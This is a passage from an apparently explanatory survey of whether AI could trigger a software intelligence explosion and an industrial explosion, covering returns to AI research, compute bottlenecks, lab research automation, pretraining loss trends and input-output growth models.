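| Vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 | 1.5× |
| Vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 | 1.6× |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 | 3.0× |

The last column assumes fixed chips and λ = 1. The language-model estimate is the most relevant, and the only one whose whole range lies above 1.

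The data behind such ratios are poor, especially on how fast efficiency improves. Suppose research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, roughly the rate at which AI companies have added staff. One study found that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, which would put λ/β at about 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without individual innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes that depend on the scale of training. Counting only that factor, efficiency grew 9 percent a year, which would put λ/β at only 0.1.

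If the number of chips is fixed, training runs can't keep growing, which could slow algorithmic progress if some innovations help more in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an innovation that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 calculations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. Part of the measured progress would then come from larger runs, and that part would stop when runs stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and runs don't grow much in that time. He wants the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

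### How long each round of improvement takes

If λ is greater than β, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that this result assumes continuous improvement. In practice, AI researchers have to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

Like the fixed delays discussed earlier, a minimum generation time would keep efficiency finite at every date. A singularity requires cycles to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. The gains must also add up without limit, though the gain from each cycle doesn't have to grow.

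Suppose each generation doubles efficiency, the first takes 12 months, and every later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. If generations can keep getting shorter without limit, efficiency reaches infinity after five years. If no generation can take less than three months, the acceleration ends after about four years, and efficiency then grows 16-fold every year.

Ord thinks a sequence like this is plausible, ending in a plateau as software approaches its limits. Progress would still be very fast, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into each year.

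This makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. Growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after is faster than exponential, but would never produce a singularity if the pattern continued. Whether a singularity occurs also depends on later returns and generation times, so no measurement over a limited period can settle the question. The choice of measure can also mislead. For example, an infinite time horizon would only mean that an AI agent never fails at the kind of task in METR's tests.

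### If experiments need compute

So far AI labour has been the only input to research. But AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes compute, and with a fixed number of chips a growing crowd of them would have to share the same experiments. How much this matters depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for each case:

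| Substitution between labour and compute | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ = 1, with compute's weight equal to γ | (1−γ)·λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

A negative β means ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

They estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that keeps its costs down will use more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper relative to wages:

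ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ·ln(wage / price of compute)

The slope of this line is σ, which Whitfill and Wu estimate at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. As compute became cheaper, the companies used so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose. This suggests that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

They then measure compute instead as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of a calculation fell over these years, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their budget on something that is getting more expensive probably can't do without it. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically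 indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and researchers can't substitute for each other at all, like left and right shoes.

The estimates point in opposite directions because spending on compute rose in both versions, but the relative price of compute fell in one and rose in the other.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The −0.10 from the regression on experiments deserves little weight because that regression compares observations that have the same training compute and so, by assumption, the same research compute. Only the number of staff can then respond to prices. The 2.58 falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently.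 Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across these checks, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold from 2.58.

Acceleration is also hard to achieve in the middle case, σ = 1. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a version in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Acceleration then requires λ/β to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Counting compute as an input also lowers the estimate of λ/β. If research compute grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's total compute did in 2024 and 2025, and staff grew 2.4-fold, combined research effort grew about threefold. Efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year then gives a λ/β of 0.84, less than half the required 1.8.

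### When AI can do only part of the research

The condition λ > β applies once AI does all the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, Tadepalli asks what it takes for progress to accelerate while some tasks still need people. The ideas equation implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

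Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research output that AI gets from a unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The tasks are hard to replace with one another. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

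efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth of research effort)

Here σ is the elasticity between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets to GATE's default of 0.61. This form has the advantage of using growth rates that researchers can try to observe today.

Efficiency returns are the same quantity as λ/β in the earlier estimates. Tadepalli combines four measures of efficiency growth into a rate of 2.5-fold a year, sets growth in research effort at 2.4-fold, and gets returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

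Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli derives the shrinking share from METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The spread of work across the 96 tasks in METR's tests then implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. These figures give capability returns of 3.45.

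Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56 percent of draws, capability returns in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. The 49 percent depends on the ranges, which Tadepalli picked to span the published evidence, so it isn't a probability. The result's heavy dependence on efficiency growth is more informative. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

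The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it doesn't resolve the objection in the previous section. It also treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers as only more efficient, although better judgement about which experiments to run could matter a lot when compute is scarce. The 96 test tasks are also weak evidence about AI research as a whole.

### Research automation inside AI companies

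OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI started counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so the extra experiments don't show that agents can replace chips. OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as others ease.

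The agents also needed help from people, who intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents did very little high-level planning.

In November OpenAI published a sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which measured how often agents finish research tasks on their own. The agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code for running models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

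These figures are good evidence that automation is advancing quickly. They are weaker evidence about Tadepalli's capability returns, because they measure success on the tasks that researchers choose to hand over, not the share of all research that AI can do. They also don't measure how much faster the company's models improve when success rates rise.

METR tried to answer that last question for Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment is hard to check from outside because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that research had sped up over the past year and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. In his response, *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) puts the speed-up from extra labour at about twofold and argues that this rules out the strongest views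 about compute bottlenecks. If σ were near zero, extra labour would have achieved almost nothing. But if σ were 0.5 and labour and compute had equal weight, research effort could double before it hit its ceiling. As Davidson acknowledges, a bottleneck could still appear later.

Tadepalli thinks METR attributed too much of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In the labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 model, a 3.5-fold increase in labour alone doubles the speed of progress, while a 3.5-fold increase in both makes it 3.5 times as fast. Allowing for the added compute reduces AI's share to less than half. With a fixed number of chips, the part of the acceleration that came from added compute would disappear.

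Better training methods may also have produced a one-off gain. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on ECI, an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, roughly doubled in speed in 2024. Coding agents weren't yet good enough to explain that, and the usual explanation is reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects the same cause. Epoch AI also finds acceleration in three of four measures of capability and links it to reasoning models. If that is right, each company sped up once, whereas a feedback loop strong enough for an explosion would keep speeding them up.

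### The faster fall in pretraining loss

The most striking data of 2026 concern pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 percent.

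*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from these data that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

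The data are strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually quickly in 2026, but the factor of seven is due as much to slow progress in earlier years as to the recent speedup. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI has since trained a model with a loss of about 0.76. That is an average fall of about 0.06 a year over four years, and the pace since February has been between two and three times that average.

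Catching up after a delay would produce the same pattern. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. This explanation fits the timing well and doesn't require AI systems to have contributed to the research.

Measurement problems could exaggerate the break too. The sample of code is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the figures could understate the earlier progress if they don't correct for the change.

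Two other measures of capability, ECI and MCI, don't show the break that appears in the loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. Loss also misses everything a model learns after pretraining, as Kaplan stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. AI progress before 2026 was therefore not necessarily as slow as the loss alone would suggest, and AI research as a whole need not have sped up sevenfold when loss began to improve faster.

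The most important missing number for judging whether a software-only explosion is under way is the compute that OpenAI used to train each model. If training compute rose sharply in 2026, the loss could have fallen faster without any improvement in software. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs. Even then, human researchers could be responsible for a faster fall at equal compute. Future models will help separate the explanations. If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should return to a slower decline once the company has used up its backlog of ideas and spare compute. A strong feedback loop should instead keep making the decline steeper for models trained with the same compute.

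## How fast could a fully automated economy double in size?

If machines can do every job, including building more machines, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. What matters then is how quickly the economy can build more of itself. The simplest model of this is

g = s/k − δ

where g is the growth rate, s is the share of output that the economy reinvests, k is the capital stock in years of output, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Capital includes the robots and chips that replace workers.

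Suppose the capital stock is worth three years of output, 5 percent of it wears out each year, and the economy reinvests 80 percent of its output. New machines add 27 percent to the stock each year, so after subtracting wear, the economy grows about 22 percent a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in 3.2 years.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth (doubling time) if capital is worth 3 years of output | Growth (doubling time) if capital is worth 1.5 years of output |
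|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% (42 years) | 8% (8.3 years) |
| 50% | 12% (5.9 years) | 28% (2.4 years) |
| 80% | 22% (3.2 years) | 48% (1.4 years) |
| 100% | 28% (2.4 years) | 62% (1.1 years) |

Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If those shares stayed the same, and each machine produced as much as before, full automation would leave growth below 2 percent a year. Very fast growth requires people to reinvest a far larger share of output, in addition to automating.

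### Saving, land and new ideas

Trammell and Korinek expect the return on saving to be very high once machines can replace people in production. In their simplest case, output is A·K + B·L, so machines (K) and people (L) add to output separately. They interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, which is 1/k in the model above. Growth continues if A stays constant and accelerates if A rises, as in the earlier example of AI workers built in factories.

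The saving rate could still fall, for example if retirees who own much of the capital spend their gains. But owners of capital currently save more than wage earners, so a shift of income towards them could also raise it. Trammell and Korinek show that, while A keeps rising, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

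Land and other natural resources don't multiply with the machines. Trammell and Korinek put these resources' share of income below 5 percent. If it stays at 5 percent, the machines' share rises from a third to 95 percent, and the multiplier on technology growth rises from 1.5 to 20. TFP growth of 1.5 percent a year could then eventually sustain economic growth of 30 percent. But growth would approach that rate slowly, initially rising by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year if it started at 22 percent.

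If resources are hard to replace, their share of income will rise, and output will eventually grow only as fast as people or machines learn to use resources better. Trammell and Korinek think resources are unlikely to limit growth in this way in the foreseeable future, partly because humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But energy use would grow 5,000-fold after only about 12 doublings. If it grew in step with output, an economy growing 22 percent a year would need all of that sunlight in about 40 years, and one that doubled every year would need it in about 12.

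Trammell and Korinek conclude in their survey, published in its final form in 2026, that automating production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, but automating research alone might not. If machines do both, growth can become hyperbolic whatever the value of β.

### Output that grows with compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a related result by treating compute as the scarce input. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning that computers can do every kind of work if they have enough compute. As compute grows, the economy automates all the work that growth depends on. In the simplest case, output becomes

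Y = A·(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to do what people do, and A is now the output from one unit of compute. People still produce something, but growth no longer depends on them. Once Q is much larger than H, output grows at the same rate as compute.

Compute could take a while to match the work of the world's people. Restrepo puts one person's work at between 10^15 and 10^18 calculations a second. At the low end, everyone in the world together is equivalent to nearly 10^25. The AI chips in existence in September 2025 could perform somewhat more than 10^22, so compute would have to grow about 500-fold to match people. Until then, a large percentage increase in compute would raise output by a much smaller percentage.

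If AI also does research, output grows at 1 + 1/β times the growth rate of compute, or 1.3 times with the economy-wide β of 3.1. Restrepo finds no singularity in this case because he assumes that compute grows at a steady exponential rate set outside the model. But in a fully automated economy, machines also build the chip factories and power plants, so the growth rate of compute depends on how fast they can build everything they need.

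### What each industry needs from the others

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could double in size. He uses the 2017 US input-output tables, which are official records of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For each industry, he needs to know what materials it uses up, what buildings and equipment it needs, and how quickly the buildings and equipment wear out.

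Consider an economy with only one industry, which makes machines out of machines. For every dollar of output a year, it uses up 40 cents' worth as parts, needs a dollar's worth of equipment and spends 10 cents replacing what wears out. This leaves 50 cents for new equipment, so the industry can grow by 50 percent a year. With 402 industries, the corresponding equation for each good is

output = materials used up + replacements + g × capital required

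where all the industries that use the good contribute to the right-hand side. The method, which John von Neumann developed, finds the mix of industries that lets all of them grow at the same rate g, with g as high as possible. Nothing goes to consumption.

Binder finds that this economy would double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. He measures physical output rather than GDP, because prices would change so much. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind the article, shows how the growth rate changes as he adds costs one by one:

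| What the calculation includes | Growth rate (doubling time) with plants used as they are today | Growth rate (doubling time) with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Plus the cost of robots and compute | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Plus more expensive mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
| Plus construction delays | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
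| Plus consumption | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

These rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.61 means output grows 84 percent a year. The last row uses a standard economic model of saving, in which people consume enough to cut growth roughly in half. The article's figure of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output appears to leave out construction delays and more expensive resources. With both included, the comparable figure is about 2.2 years, even if plants run day and night.

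### Why this is faster than the simple model

The simple model gives growth of 22 percent a year, while Binder's calculation, with free labour and plants used as much as they are today, gives 61 percent. Reinvesting everything instead of 80 percent raises the simple model's rate to 28 percent. Most of the remaining gap comes from how much capital the economy needs. The simple model assumes three years of GDP, but according to the appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder counts about $34 trillion of capital, or 1.7 years of US GDP in 2017. With the 1.7 figure as well, the simple model gives 54 percent.

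The rest comes from changing what the economy produces. An economy that only builds productive capacity doesn't need restaurants or clothes shops. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, construction rises from 5 to 20 percent of output and machinery from 1 to 17 percent, while making robots takes only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent.

Running plants day and night raises growth further because the same equipment produces more. When Binder includes delays and consumption but keeps plants' current operating hours, the doubling time is 3.0 years, close to the simple model's 3.2. The detailed tables are therefore most useful for showing that no single industry makes rapid growth impossible. Whether the economy doubles in one year or three depends mainly on how much people consume and how intensively they use the machines.

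Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster, because materials tied up in an unfinished factory could have been producing more machines. In a one-industry version, g = a·e^(−g·T), where g is the annual growth rate, a is the growth rate without delays, and T is the delay in years. If a is 0.8, a one-year delay cuts growth to 0.49. Doubling a to 1.6 raises growth only to 0.75. Improvements in production therefore bring smaller and smaller gains unless construction also gets faster.

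### The first doubling takes longer

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools and hardly any autonomous robots. To study the transition, Binder imagines a planner who divides the output of 71 broader sectors between consumption and new capacity. Electricity generation, which is already large and takes a lot of capital to expand, doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

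A small example gives a similar pattern. Suppose an ordinary economy produces 100 units a year and invests 10 of them in a separate automated economy. The automated economy reinvests everything it makes, which lets it grow at a rate of 0.5 a year, and its capital is worth 1.5 years of its output. Total output doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.0 years later. The first doubling is slower because the automated economy starts from nothing. If the ordinary economy invests one unit a year instead of 10, the first doubling takes 8.7 years, only about twice as long.

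Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. More people might even work in factories during the boom. Abundance would come later, because giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, adds an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers. It suggests that better individual performance could double physical output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. This looks optimistic, because the estimate for firms assumes that the average firm could match the best ones, and some of the difference between them has nothing to do with management.

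### How fast robots could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long the number of robots would take to double. The most recent doubling took six years. For robots that can build more robots, they use two methods, both of which assume today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI labour.

The first method compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing adds about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar reduce this estimate to a year or less because AI could run factories day and night and manage them better.

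The other method estimates how quickly a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would repay a cost of $100,000 in five months. But the economy would have to build new robot factories, and building them within months would be very expensive. Allowing for this lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour in robot production brings it back down to about one year.

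This agreement with Binder's result is weaker support than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method. They also call their work a rough research note. Applying it to the real world, they tentatively conclude that the first doublings would take a few years, rather than months or decades.

The main addition is a learning curve. In many industries, costs fall by a similar percentage each time production doubles. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same investment buys twice as many, so their number grows twice as fast.

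| Technology | Doublings of production needed to halve costs |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Computer hardware industries | 1–2.5 |
| Energy industries | 2–10 |
| Chemical industries | 1–10 |
| Economy as a whole | 3 |

Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and the number of robots in the equation reaches infinity after six years. If the growth rate doubles after every five doublings instead, this takes ten years.

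Growth would hit physical limits first. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but an automated economy would also have to build things like chip factories. The learning curves may not hold at such speeds either. They come mostly from industries that had years to learn from each doubling, and engineers might learn less from one that takes a few months. Factories and mines would also have to get cheaper, or they would limit robot production.

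### Can robots replace workers?

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, since such jobs already include spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. This is good evidence that machines under skilled control can do delicate work, but weaker evidence that they can do it cheaply, because, as Binder notes, remote control was worth the cost only where a person couldn't be present.

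The central case assumes a robot that costs $30,000 and an AI that needs as many calculations as the human brain, by one estimate. In the technical series, making robots and chips ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants are used as they are today. Growth would still be extremely fast, but the effect isn't small. Binder's article, by contrast, says that even a tenfold increase in these costs wouldn't affect growth much.

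The robots also don't have to do every task. Binder points out that if people still handle one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could let production grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This assumes that workers can move to the remaining tasks, and that machines can take over those tasks before production reaches the 20-fold limit.

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chip factories might be very hard to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that companies could offset long construction times by starting more factories in advance. He acknowledged that the broad sectors in his transition model could hide such a bottleneck and that he hadn't investigated it in detail. Even though chips are a small share of total cost, a shortage could still stop production if nothing can replace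 them.

### Older methods and scarce fuel

The tables describe how American firms produced things in 2017, using methods chosen when human workers were expensive, so Binder thinks the result is conservative. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that better use of existing and historical methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. An automated mine, for example, doesn't need offices or meals for staff. Cheap robot labour may also make it worthwhile to return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate implied by US tables has more than halved since 1947, because American industry now uses much more capital per unit of output.

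These gains are less certain than the original calculation. Some require cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and Binder isn't sure how far engineers could take this. Others come from combining methods from different decades, although many products have changed too much to compare.

Growth would also use up the easiest deposits of fuel and metal. Metal depletion has little effect in Binder's model because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Oil matters more because he estimates that building a fourfold larger economy with today's methods would largely exhaust it. With plants running day and night, and before construction delays, switching to solar electricity with four hours of battery storage lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, while switching to nuclear power lowers it to 0.50. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage wouldn't be enough for reliable solar power,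 so the solar figure is probably too high. His article puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

### Would anyone choose to grow this fast?

The willingness to reinvest is harder to test. Another commenter asked who would buy all these goods if people remained in control and didn't want their consumption to double every year. Binder's main answer is that countries would compete. If two countries start at the same size and one reinvests everything while the other consumes half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years. A government that fears its neighbour may feel it has to keep up. This argument is strongest for weapons and the industry behind them. It is weaker if governments can agree to limit an arms race, or if the machines' owners would rather enjoy their wealth.

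Binder responds similarly to concerns about regulation. If one country banned the robots, others could build them and become much richer, so a lasting ban would need nearly every country to agree. He expects slow adoption to delay the expansion by a few years at most. His calculations support this for ordinary permit delays, since even if the average building took two years to become useful, the economy would double in about a year and a half with plants running day and night. Governments could have a much larger effect by capping the number of robots or the land and energy they may use, and a temporary cap in the few countries able to make advanced chips might delay growth for a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but still listed regulation and physical bottlenecks among the main open questions.

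*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) objects more generally that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible, "but say very little about its likelihood". This is true of the input-output calculation, which assumes full automation. Binder partly concedes the point in the technical series, where he writes that forecasts of slow growth amount to predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. But his article says that AGI *will* set off the explosion. That claim depends on his arguments about robots, competition and regulation, and he doesn't put a probability on any of them.

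## How far do tasks left to people hold growth back?

An economy that doubles every year needs machines that can do practically every job. If people still have to do some of the work, growth depends on how far everything else can expand without more human labor. Economists who expect modest growth from AI mostly point to weak links, meaning essential tasks that improve slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

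The same thing happens within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. In the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) attributes this to the other tasks radiologists do. When software speeds up one part of a job, the remaining parts become more valuable, unless the software can do those too.

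### Spending moves to whatever improves slowly

Suppose production needs machine work, X, and human work, Z, in equal measure, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5. Total output, Y, is then given by

1/Y = 0.5/X + 0.5/Z

If human work stays at 1 while machine work grows, the results are:

| Machine work | Total output | Share of spending on machine work | Gain from 10% more machine work |
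|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.1% |

Machine work becomes so cheap that people spend less of their income on it, even though they use 100 times as much. Further progress in machines then adds very little to growth, because it applies to only 1 percent of spending. Economists call this shift of spending towards slowly improving work Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Jones describes the constraint on growth in *AI and Economic Growth* (2025) as whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

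Computers have followed this pattern. Their share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers are now used almost everywhere. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, since the share would otherwise have risen as computing got cheaper. But the figures were released in December 2024, so they miss most of the AI build-out, which could push the share up again.

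### What free tasks would add

The same equation shows how much output would rise if AI made some tasks free. In a competitive market, the share of spending on machine work is s = 0.5·Y/X, so the first term on the right-hand side, 0.5/X, equals s/Y. If machine work becomes unlimited, that term disappears and leaves (1−s)/Y. Output therefore rises by a factor of

1/(1−s)

Making tasks free would raise output by 2 percent if they accounted for 2 percent of costs, by 43 percent if they accounted for 30 percent, and by 100 percent if they accounted for half. These figures assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5 and that the people and machines freed from those tasks add nothing to the remaining ones. For other values of σ below 1, output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the cost share of the tasks made free. If everything freed moves to the remaining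 tasks and is equally useful there, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1−s).

| Assumptions | s = 2% | s = 30% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2, nothing moves | 0.5% | 9% | 19% |
| σ = 0.5, nothing moves | 2% | 43% | 100% |
| σ = 0.2, everything moves | 2.6% | 56% | 138% |
| σ = 0.5, everything moves | 4.1% | 104% | 300% |

Jones's best-known example is infinite software. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. This estimate assumes σ = 0.5 and includes only the work that software does today. AI that writes unlimited software might also let computers take over work that people do now, which would raise s.

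Jones also considers AI that replaces all cognitive labour. According to Conversable Economist, he finds that GDP would rise 19 percent if that labour made up half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives the same figure for σ = 0.2 when none of the freed inputs move to the remaining tasks. If half of them moved and were equally useful there, the gain would be 78 percent.

Amdahl's law is a related rule from computer science. The essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies it to work. If a fraction f of a job can't be sped up, speeding up the rest can make the whole job at most 1/f times as fast. This matches the economic formula when σ is zero and all the time saved goes into the remaining tasks.

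### Cheap computing and steady growth

In the working paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, which is growth of roughly 45 percent a year for half a century. Over the same period, US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it had since 1870.

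This record shows that a very large improvement in one input needn't speed up the whole economy, though computing may still have contributed a lot. Jones suggests that electricity, engines and computers may each have kept growth from slowing as new ideas got harder to find. AI could be the next technology to do that, in which case growth would stay near 2 percent even if AI contributed a lot.

Automation can also produce steady growth, as in Aghion and colleagues' example of machines that gradually take over research. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks in production every year, the same workforce concentrates on fewer tasks, and with σ = 0.5 output per person eventually grows at 1/(1−0.5), or 2 percent a year. After 70 years people do only half as many tasks, but growth is still 2 percent a year.

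Along this path, capital's share of income rises as machines take over new tasks and falls as the tasks they already do get cheaper, and the two effects cancel out. US data look broadly similar. By one estimate, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent.

### How much past growth came from automation

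That estimate comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, who measure automation's part in past US growth and use the results to simulate the future. In their model, a firm switches a task from people to machines when machines become cheaper. At that moment both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people hardly do:

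TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline adds people's improvement to all other sources of TFP growth.

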